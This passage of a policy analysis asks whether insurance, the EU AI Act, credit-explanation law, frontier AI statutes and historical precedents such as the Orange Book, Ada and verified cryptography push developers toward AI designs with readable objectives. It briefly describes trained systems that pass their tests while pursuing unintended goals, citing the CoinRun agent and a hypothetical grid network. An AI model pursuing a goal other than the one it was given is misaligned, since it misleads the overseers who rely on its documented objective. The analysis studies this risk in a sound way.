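Policy limits also give insurers little reason to reward a design that makes the worst disasters less likely. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has $50 million of cover. An inspectable design that halved this chance would reduce society's expected loss by $5 million a year but the insurer's by only $2,500. A competitive insurer would cut the premium by about $2,500, or not at all if the policy excluded catastrophes.

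Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest copying the American system for nuclear accidents, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. AI developers could form a similar mutual insurer and pay for one another's disasters. They would have much more reason than an outside insurer to inspect each other's designs, and to charge less for a readable objective if they found it made disasters less likely. A government that agreed to cover the largest losses could also demand safety measures in return.

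## Do the EU AI Act's high-risk rules favour inspectable objectives?

Unlike the rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices, the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems for certain sensitive uses to document "what the system is designed to optimise for". A written description is enough, so the developer of an end-to-end system can comply without building a readable objective into it. If the Act favours readable designs, it does so mainly because their developers can comply more cheaply.

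### Which systems the duties cover, and when

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting job applicants or keeping an electricity supply safe. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the company that uses it, such as a bank.

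The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Example | Rules that apply | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Credit scoring | The high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Insulin controller | The high-risk duties, assessed together with the product | 2 August 2028 |
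| Machinery, now in Section B | Factory robot | Machinery law, which the European Commission must amend to reflect the duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Vehicles and aircraft, in Section B | Robotaxi, flight controller | Each sector's own law | When that law changes |

Most of the Act therefore does not apply directly to driving and flying, where the evidence on readable designs is best. Under the Omnibus, sector laws are expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". For aviation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components, but existing authorities keep their own approval procedures. Carmakers will face requirements like the Act's mainly through vehicle law, which currently does not favour readable planners.

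Medical devices stay in Section A for now, though in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B. By August 2027 it must specify where it will relax the Act's duties because a product law already gives equal protection. This could reduce duplicate work for device makers.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. So a bank's supplier could release an opaque credit model in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. The exemption might help readable designs a little, because a company could more easily argue that a change is insignificant if it edited one weight than if it retrained a network. But one weight can matter a great deal, as it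 did in the delivery-van example.

### The same objective in two files

Suppose two companies sell systems that decide which parts of an electricity grid to disconnect during an overload. The first system has a planner with a cost function that adds 1 for each household disconnected and 5,000 for each hospital. The second is an end-to-end neural network trained with the same formula as a penalty.

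Annex IV of the Act requires each provider's technical documentation to describe what the system is designed to optimise for, the general logic of its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the system's architecture, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. Both companies can describe their system's objective in the same words and give the same weights.

The sentence describes how the first system actually chooses, but only what the developer wanted the second system's network to learn. If hospitals and large numbers of households never competed for power in training, the network might have learned to protect whichever area uses the most electricity. The CoinRun agent's developers could likewise have truthfully written that they had designed it to collect coins.

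Annex IV also requires signed test reports and descriptions of the system's limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes, which might expose the difference. But a network could pass the provider's tests and still have the wrong goal in situations the tests didn't cover, and its documentation would still be complete.

An outside assessor could check the first company's claim by recalculating some of the planner's choices. But most Annex III uses involve no outside assessor. The Omnibus lists the types of system that assessment bodies can apply to assess, and biometric systems are the only Annex III use on the list. Other Annex III providers assess their own systems, though authorities can ask for the documentation later.

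Under the Product Liability Directive, a court could also order either company to disclose these weights.

### Finding and reducing risks

Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The readable grid system has an advantage here because anyone can see from the formula that the planner will disconnect a hospital to spare more than 5,000 households. The company can therefore decide in advance whether to raise the hospital's weight or forbid such plans. The second company has to find its system's threshold by simulating many overloads, and retraining may change it.

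Article 9 still requires both companies to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The first company cannot learn from reading the formula whether its system correctly detects which cables feed the hospital. A readable objective saves some of the work of finding faults, but little of the work of measuring how often the whole system fails.

The article might help readable designs more by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. If a readable planner would remove a risk that an end-to-end network leaves in place, a regulator could argue that the provider should have used the planner. This resembles the American argument about a reasonable alternative design.

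The argument has two weaknesses. First, Article 9 requires "adequate" design, and a provider could reduce the same risk by adding an explicit checker to its network. Second, legislators softened a stricter version that would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final text requires them to do so only as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be judged acceptable.

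### Transparency and human oversight

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to operate transparently enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The grid operator therefore needs to know what a recommendation means, how reliable it is and when to distrust it, but not the objective behind it.

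Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system while it runs, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. An operator who sees "disconnect District 4: cost 3,200; disconnect District 7: cost 8,100, one hospital" can quickly spot a bad reason. But the article mentions interpretation tools that operators can use, so the second company could instead supply software that highlights which readings most influenced the network. Stop buttons and overrides work equally well with either design.

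The article also requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. A readable score could reduce the bias by giving operators something to check, but it could also increase the bias if the score's apparent precision persuades them that the inputs must be right.

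### The duty to be accurate

The Act's accuracy requirement can work against inspectable designs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose.

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which need not be the best available. Suppose a readable recruitment tool correctly predicts which of two candidates will perform better in 78% of cases, and an opaque rival does so in 80%. Both could comply. But both companies now have to publish their accuracy figures, so buyers who might never have noticed the readable tool's penalty can see it. The Act requires no comparable figure for how well people can inspect the two tools.

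The appropriate level may also rise over time. Providers following the draft risk-management standard would consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. If nearly every recruitment tool reached 90%, a company would struggle to defend one at 78%, however readable it was.

Article 15's robustness rules treat inspectable and end-to-end designs more equally. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans, so an end-to-end system with a simple rule-based backup could qualify. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also prevent biased outputs from distorting what the systems learn next. This makes continual learning more expensive, but the duty applies to neither a cost function nor a network that stays fixed after training.

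### A discount for systems without training

The Act explicitly relaxes one set of requirements based on how a system works. Providers that train models must meet quality requirements for their training, validation and testing data, but if a system involves no training, the requirements apply only to its testing data. The first grid company would benefit if engineers had written its whole system by hand. If its planner used a trained network to forecast demand, the company would have to meet the data requirements for that network.

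Some hand-written software falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written. A planner that searches for the best action is probably covered, since the Omnibus lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among AI technologies, alongside expert systems and several kinds of machine learning. The definition also covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so legislators expected some high-risk systems to have no written objective.

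The technology list may put hybrids at a small disadvantage. It specifies which kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to assess, and a planner that uses trained image recognition falls under at least two of them, so a provider that needs an outside assessment might have fewer bodies to choose from.

### What the draft standards add

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to comply, so the standards could matter more in practice than the Act's wording. Many are unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality-management standard, EN 18286, as published and the risk-management standard, EN 18228, as still under development.

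CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the May draft of EN 18228. It describes a process in which providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, test, control the risks, and monitor the system after sale. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify the acceptable levels. It covers AI systems in general and repeats the Act's definition of them, which includes systems with implicit objectives.

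The draft also ranks ways to control risk. According to VDE, a German engineering association, inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. This order might favour a readable objective over a checker added to a network. In the grid example, a cost function that rules out disconnecting hospitals would probably count as safe design, while a separate checker that blocks such plans seems closer to a protective measure. But the second company could argue that its training penalty is part of the design too. The ranking would distinguish between the two systems only if assessors wanted proof that the design feature still controls the finished system.

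Explanation falls mostly under a different family of standards, EN 18229, whose first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Its third part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight in more detail and was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. National authorities have meanwhile issued their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AESIA. Until the standards are final, companies cannot be sure how much explanation will be enough, which gives them a reason to postpone an expensive change of architecture.

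### Giving reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting applicants since the 1970s, so credit scoring shows how companies respond when the law requires explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation's official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

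A traditional scorecard makes this easy. It adds up points for each factor, and the lender approves applicants who score above a pass mark. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 2 |
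| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 145 | 185 | 40 |

The main reason for the refusal is that the applicant is using too much of her credit limit. The table also shows that 35 more points for that factor would change the result by taking her to 180.

Boosted trees, a common machine-learning method, add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. A factor's effect can depend on the others, so it may not be worth a fixed number of points. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only if an applicant both uses most of her credit limit and has a short credit history. A popular explanation method, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages over the orders in which the two factors could be added and assigns 20 points to each. This splits the deduction fairly, but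 it could mislead an applicant who wants to know what to do, because fixing either problem alone would restore all 40 points.

American law has not stopped lenders from using such models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders and their suppliers responded largely by calculating reasons after the model makes its prediction. Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning extensively, while scorecards remain common at banks.

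### The Dun and Bradstreet ruling

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun and Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after Dun and Bradstreet automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

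The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

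This ruling gives readable designs only a limited advantage. A company that discloses its entire cost function may still fail to comply if an ordinary person cannot understand it. A company with an opaque model can change one item in the applicant's data, run the model again and report the new result, which is exact for that change and doesn't require anyone to read the model. The readable design has an advantage only when someone asks which principles the company applied, because an approximate explanation of a network may be wrong about them.

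Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It may help most where a bank employee uses a score to make the final decision, because the older right in data protection law concerns automated decisions. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, written just before the Act was adopted, questions the value of a second right to an explanation if data protection law already gives one, but accepts that it could still be useful.

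Article 86's right to explanation has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by European consumer groups, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Even this demanding standard concerns the reasons for one decision, not an objective someone could edit.

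### What the readable scorecard costs a lender

Several studies have measured how much accuracy lenders give up by using simpler models. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several, including random forests (which average many decision trees), predicted default better than logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard. The gap can be small. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster and colleagues, 2022) found that, for US mortgages, a random forest ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter about 86% of the time, compared with about 85% for a standard logistic model.

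A carefully built readable model may close the accuracy gap. A team led from Duke University built one for a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The model divides risk into understandable subscores, and the team reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data. That dataset was fairly small and already contained well-chosen factors, which favours simple models.

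Small differences can still be worth money. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year, earns €600 on each one that is repaid and loses €5,400 on each default. Its default rate is 4.0% with a scorecard and 3.8% with boosted trees.

| Model | Defaults | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 4,000 | €36.0 million |
| Boosted trees | 3,800 | €37.2 million |

The scorecard's penalty is €1.2 million, or about 3% of profit. If explaining and validating the trees costs an extra €500,000 a year, the lender should switch to them. If the lender made only 10,000 loans, the trees would earn €120,000 more, so it should keep the scorecard. As with robotaxi certification, a fixed compliance cost favours the readable design mainly in small markets.

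Credit scoring is only indirect evidence about inspectable objectives, because a scorecard estimates risk and does not set the lender's goal. With the figures above, a loan is profitable on average if the chance of default is below 600 ÷ (600 + 5,400) = 10%. Anyone can read and edit that rule whether the estimate comes from a scorecard or from boosted trees. A bank that uses trees and a written cut-off already has an inspectable objective with an opaque input, like the car whose planner receives its collision risk from a perception network. Explanation rules make opaque estimates harder to use, while writing down the objective takes almost no effort.

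### Two readings of the Act

One argument that the Act indirectly favours readable designs is that they make compliance slightly cheaper in several ways. A provider whose system runs on a readable cost function can copy the function into the documentation, identify some risks by calculation, show operators why the system made each choice, and give applicants explanations that match how the decision was calculated. If the system involves no training, the provider also avoids most of the data requirements. These savings are small, but together they might offset a performance penalty of a few per cent for a company that sells to a few hundred hospitals or utilities.

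On the other reading, a company can meet every duty with an end-to-end system and explanations added afterwards. It documents the training objective, supplies an interpretation tool, adds a stop button, declares the system's accuracy and reruns the model when someone asks for reasons. This reading fits the text better because the law expressly covers systems with implicit objectives, requires information about explanatory abilities only where applicable, and lets most Annex III providers assess their own compliance.

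The first reading would be much stronger if standards or courts required evidence that the finished system pursues the documented objective. The second grid company would then have to show that its network gives a hospital the same weight as 5,000 households, including in overloads that were absent from its training data. Nobody can yet show that reliably for a large network, but the first company could do it by showing the planner's code.

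## Can rules for regulated markets change how frontier AI is built?

Rules for credit scoring, aircraft or insulin pumps apply to products with a particular use, while developers sell frontier models for almost any use. Such rules could still affect frontier models if designs from regulated markets spread to the general market. The US military hoped that secure operating systems and a programming language it had mandated would spread this way, but the results were disappointing. Mathematically verified cryptography had no comparable mandate, but most web browsers adopted it once it ran as fast as ordinary code.

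### From a protected market to a general one

A design can spread beyond regulated markets through shared development costs. If hospitals and grid operators pay a company to develop a good readable planner, the company can offer it to other customers at little extra cost. A government can also buy only designs it can inspect, in the hope that suppliers will make one product for all customers rather than two. Common standards can spread a design further, because engineers learn its tools and buyers outside the regulated market may start asking for certification.

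Companies may also follow the strictest rule everywhere to sell one version worldwide. When the rule is European, this is called the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected it for parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal, and especially for large American companies with high-risk systems. The effect depends on how much the regulated market is worth and how much it costs to maintain separate versions. Limiting a readable objective to one version would be expensive, because it affects a model's design from the start.

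But a company can also leave the regulated market or build a second product for it. Suppose its revenue is R, and a fraction r comes from customers who must buy a readable design. Selling that design to everyone would lose a fraction p of the remaining revenue. Leaving the regulated market would lose r × R, and a second product would cost D. If we ignore other costs, the company sells the readable design to everyone only if

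p × (1 − r) × R < the smaller of r × R and D.

In this invented example, R is $10 billion and D is $300 million.

| Regulated share of revenue | Loss from leaving that market | Largest penalty at which everyone gets the readable design |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | 1.0% |
| 5% | $500 million | 3.2% |
| 20% | $2 billion | 3.8% |
| 50% | $5 billion | 6.0% |

Once the regulated market is worth more than $300 million, the cost of a second product determines the largest penalty a company could accept. If a second product cost $2 billion, a company with 20% of its revenue in the regulated market could accept a penalty of 25%. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for designs that are expensive to duplicate.

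No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its revenue that comes from regulated uses. The usage data from Demirer and colleagues feature programming, translation and role-play, which are mostly unregulated, so the share may be small. The r in the formula is smaller still, because it counts only customers who must buy a readable design, and today's rules usually don't require that of a bank or hospital using a frontier model.

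### The Orange Book's ladder

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. The department wanted machines that could hold secret files while people without clearance used them for other work. It had earlier paid contractors to develop such systems, but now it would evaluate commercial products and let the market supply them.

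The higher classes required the system to enforce a rule that anyone could read. Roughly, a program could not read data classified above its clearance, or write data it had read to a less secret location. A component called a security kernel checked every access. It resembled an explicit checker, with the advantage that it was meant to be small enough for people to analyse completely.

| Class | What it mainly added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
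|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer controls and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and include repeat evaluations of the same product. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and managed security development at Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker. He writes that the evaluation centre expected companies to start at C2, move quickly to B1, and then do the "real work" of building systems at B2 and above. But 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or lower.

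Even A1 did not require a proof about the finished code. In one early project, trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 statements, roughly the size of Digital's, would have taken one specialist 35 to 110 years. The centre planned but never introduced a higher class that would include the code.

Companies also weighed the requirements against performance. IBM expected a C2 rating for its access-control product RACF, but received C1 in 1984. People said at the time that this was because RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the system too much, though a competing product included it and got C2.

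By 1990, commercial customers had shown that they did not want secrecy labels. The government had already lowered its target with a 1987 policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The policy worked, largely because most suppliers had their standard operating systems evaluated at that class. C2 features such as access controls on files are now common, although Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added them anyway.

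### Why Digital cancelled its security kernel

Digital designed its VAX security kernel to earn an A1 security rating. The kernel let one VAX computer run several ordinary operating systems at different levels of secrecy, so customers could keep their existing software. Lipner and another engineer conceived it in 1981, and a slow prototype first ran Digital's VMS operating system in July 1984. By early 1989, the developers were using the kernel for nearly all their own work. Outside customers began full trials late that year, and Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

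After limited tuning, the kernel delivered between 30% and 90% of the capacity of ordinary VMS, depending on the workload, which is a performance penalty of 10% to 70%. By Leike's measure, the performance tax was between 11% and 233%.

Delay seems to have done at least as much damage as this overhead. By the time the kernel had been in development for eight years, the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Many of them had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Digital could have fixed these problems, but did not expect sales to cover the cost of the work.

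The government caused some of the shortage of buyers. Export controls on the top classes would have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. Agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived or weakened the requirement, so a supplier could win the contract with a cheaper, more modern and less secure product. Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that cancelling the product would cost Digital less than supporting it at a loss.

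Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When it considered an A1 version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market for a B3 system, and the company settled for B3.

Lipner concludes that government "did not represent a sufficient market" to fundamentally change how companies built their products, and he doubts that the ratings were worth their cost. Evaluators demanded design documents even for C2 systems, so suppliers hired people to write documents that satisfied evaluators but did not guide developers. When independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones. A safety case for an AI system could fail in the same way if developers wrote it mainly for the assessor.

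### The end of the Ada mandate

The programming language Ada shows that a design can do well in a protected market and still fail to spread beyond it. The Department of Defense created Ada in the 1970s to replace a confusing variety of languages, commonly estimated at 450 or more, and to encourage better engineering. It required Ada for new software from 1987 and hoped that companies outside defence would adopt it too.

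The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) found that most programmers had not adopted the programming language Ada. By one estimate, Ada accounted for 2% of computer applications in the United States, and fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. Only six of the 53 leading computer science departments taught it. In job advertisements, fewer than 3% of references to languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++.

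Ada's problems began with its tools. Production-quality compilers took several years to appear after 1980, and early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and had more potential buyers, so they usually came first for each new processor. Commercial products such as databases came with ready-made connections for C programs, while Ada programmers waited months or years for theirs or wrote their own. Ada compilers had caught up in quality by 1997, but many organisations had already invested in other languages and did not want to reconsider.

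Meanwhile, the commercial software market had grown so much that the military's share shrank. A readable AI design could face the same difficulty. Even if it matched an end-to-end model on every test, customers might avoid it if coding tools and connected services were all built for end-to-end models and staff were trained to use those.

The National Research Council judged that Ada gave weapons and other combat software higher quality at a lower lifetime cost, though it admitted that the data were incomplete. The military had more than 50 million lines of such code. The council advised keeping the Ada requirement for combat software, dropping it elsewhere, and spending about $15 million a year on tools and support, which it warned the commercial market alone would not sustain.

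The council also found that the mandate was weak in practice. Projects that wanted another language were supposed to request a waiver, but many ignored the process.

The department went further than the council advised. Hamilton, who headed the military's Ada office in 1997, and Pape recall in *Ada* (2017) that by May 1996 there were well-founded rumours that the agency responsible for supporting Ada intended to stop. On 29 April 1997, Paige, the assistant secretary of defense in charge of the policy, told the armed services in *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997) that they should still consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to choose another language. He replaced the mandate with an engineering judgement about each system's costs, risks and ability to work with other systems.

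### Verified cryptography in browsers

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two have to agree on a secret key, often with a method called Curve25519. The method uses numbers too long for a processor to handle in one piece, so programmers split them into parts and use intricate shortcuts to do the arithmetic. A rare mistake in carrying a digit could weaken the encryption. Formal verification removes that risk with a computer-checked proof that the code gives the correct result for every possible input.

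Mozilla announced in September 2017 that it was adding a verified version of Curve25519 to Firefox. The verified code completed 19,500 operations a second on 64-bit computers, 29% more than the old code's 15,100. The new code came from HACL*, a library developed by academic and industrial researchers.

*Shipping (some) HACL*, an account by an engineer who worked on the integration, states that new code in Firefox's cryptographic library could not reduce performance, had to be readable enough for review, and had to run on every supported platform or have a fallback. Reviewers accepted some awkward machine-generated code that they would have rejected if a person had written it. Later replacements brought larger speed gains. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020) reports a further 27% for Curve25519 on 64-bit computers, nearly ten times the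 speed on 32-bit ones, and double the speed for a common encryption method.

Google adopted verified code from the Fiat Cryptography project. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020) measured how many processor cycles a Curve25519 operation takes on one Intel chip.

| Code | Cycles | Compared with Fiat Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest hand-written assembly | 121,444 | 20% fewer |
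| Fiat Cryptography, verified | 152,195 | – |
| HACL*, verified | 154,982 | 2% more |
| Best-known fast C code | 168,502 | 11% more |

Fiat Cryptography's verified code was faster than the best-known C code but needed 25% more cycles than the fastest assembly, and Google still used it in its library. Writing assembly for each type of processor takes rare expertise, whereas Fiat Cryptography generates code from a general template when someone supplies the numbers for a particular curve and processor. Erbsen and colleagues say that maintainers also appreciated having fewer bugs to worry about. Buyers may therefore accept a verified design that performs worse than the best possible rival if it outperforms the product they already have and costs less to maintain.

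In 2020, Chrome had about 60% of the browser market, and about 90% of connections used one of the two relevant curves, so the verified code handled roughly half of all secure browser connections. *Fiat Cryptography*, an undated presentation from the project, estimates the share at probably over 95%.

Verified cryptography had advantages that a readable frontier model would lack. The correct answer to a multiplication is easy to define, but nobody can write a comparably short definition of a good answer to an arbitrary request. Engineers could also replace one small component without changing the rest of the browser, and a few maintainers could make that decision for billions of users without the users noticing.

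Even here, proofs cover only part of the code. *GCD* (2026) describes a handwritten C routine in Google's library. Researchers copied its algorithm into Fiat Cryptography and proved the copy correct, but nothing formally links the proof to the C code in use, so later differences between the copy and the C code may go unnoticed.

### What frontier AI laws ask for

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires an inspectable objective. They require developers to describe, test and report on their models.

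| Law | Main duties | What it asks about design |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for models with systemic risk, also evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | A description of the architecture and of what the model is designed to optimise for |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days | No particular design |
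| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No particular design |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's documentation duty uses the same wording as the high-risk rules about what a system is designed to optimise for. As with the two grid companies, a developer can meet this duty by describing its training objective.

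The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to an exception. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, and ways to make the model's chain of thought transparent. Developers that follow the code can choose other measures, so it encourages work on these techniques but doesn't require it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They could cite a readable objective as one safeguard, but they could equally cite tests, filters and access restrictions.

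Three proposals in the US Congress would each set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, according to a December 2026 article in Transformer. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. As Transformer describes them, these powers concern how dangerous a model is, not how its developer built it.

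The MONITOR Act's approval requirement might still affect which architectures developers choose. DO-178 did not ban compiler optimisation, but it led Airbus to switch it off. Similarly, if a regulator required evidence that only a readable model could supply, the rule could push frontier developers towards readable models without specifying an architecture. Requiring only behavioural evaluations would not have this effect, because an end-to-end model can pass them.

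### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that AI developers provide that kind of evidence. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

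In the electricity example, an AI might propose disconnecting one district during an overload. The world model would describe how power flows through the grid and how demand might change. The specification might require the chance of cutting off a hospital to stay below one in a million. If the verifier could prove that the proposal met this limit, the system would carry out the proposal. Otherwise, a simple backup controller would take over.

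Supporters argue that tests cannot give this assurance. By the rule of three used earlier for red lights, showing a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million independent trials without a failure, and those trials must resemble the situations the system will meet. A proof covers every situation in the world model, including ones nobody thought to test.

This approach might not produce an inspectable-objective design. An end-to-end network could propose the plan, and an explicit checker could use the specification only to test whether the plan is permitted. If the specification also ranked the permitted outcomes and a planner used that ranking, the objective itself would be readable.

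The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The plan was to develop the mathematical tools, use AI to build and check the models, and demonstrate the results in areas such as electricity grids. ARIA has since focused more on the tools and less on developing its own AI systems. It funds research but cannot require anyone to use the results, so the programme could lower the cost of a verifiable design but could not protect it from cheaper rivals.

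Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that people and biology are too complicated to describe accurately enough for a strong guarantee. A perfect proof about the electricity grid would not help if the model left out a hospital's faulty backup generator.

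The history of secure computing supports this criticism. The Orange Book's mathematical model prohibited writing secret information to a less secret place, but a program that managed all of a computer's printers had to handle documents at every level of secrecy. Designers therefore made exceptions for trusted programs. Lipner reports that systems were unusable without these exceptions, but that the exceptions undermined the model's soundness. Programs could also leak information through channels the model did not include, for example by opening and closing a file in a pattern that another program could detect.

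Supporters can reply that proofs now take much less human labour. AI systems write long computer-checked proofs, so the old rate of a few verified lines a day is a poor guide to how much labour future proofs will need. But a valid proof doesn't establish that the world model is accurate or that the specification includes everything people care about. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems such as grid controllers, where engineers can measure most of what matters. It is much less developed for general-purpose assistants.

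### What an effective rule would need

To make frontier developers use readable designs, a rule would first have to make release depend on approval. An airliner cannot carry passengers without approval, whereas an Orange Book rating was a selling point that buyers could ignore. The regulator would also have to ask for evidence about the finished model's objective. If no developer could supply it, the rule would amount to a ban on new frontier models, and companies would press for waivers. So a readable design that works reasonably well would have to exist before the rule could favour it.

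Approval would have to be quick or apply to every developer. The US government took five years to evaluate Blacker, a network security system that reached A1 in 1991. At the 50-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, even a six-month review would leave a developer with about a seventh of an unreviewed rival's effective compute. If all faced the same review, none would lose ground to the others, though customers would wait longer for better models.

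The rules would also have to keep unapproved rivals out of the market. Ada's mandate was weak because projects could ignore it, and secure operating systems lost sales when agencies waived their own requirements. There are more ways around a rule in frontier AI. People can keep running an open-weight model after a regulator prohibits it, and a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. A rule that applied only to sales would not cover that internal use, even though a model that helps build its successors may be among the most dangerous.

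The rule would also need international reach. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best public closed models by the equivalent of a 2.7-fold difference in compute. If an American rule required a readable design with a compute penalty larger than 2.7-fold, customers could get better performance from the Chinese model. The United States could ban that model at home, but American companies would still have to compete with it abroad.

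Countries eventually coordinated on computer security. The Orange Book scheme accepted only American suppliers, so other governments set up their own schemes, and companies often had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999, 16 years after the Orange Book appeared, an international agreement called the Common Criteria replaced the American and European criteria. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. By then, its members had stopped examining product designs in detail and were moving to narrow tests of particular security features.
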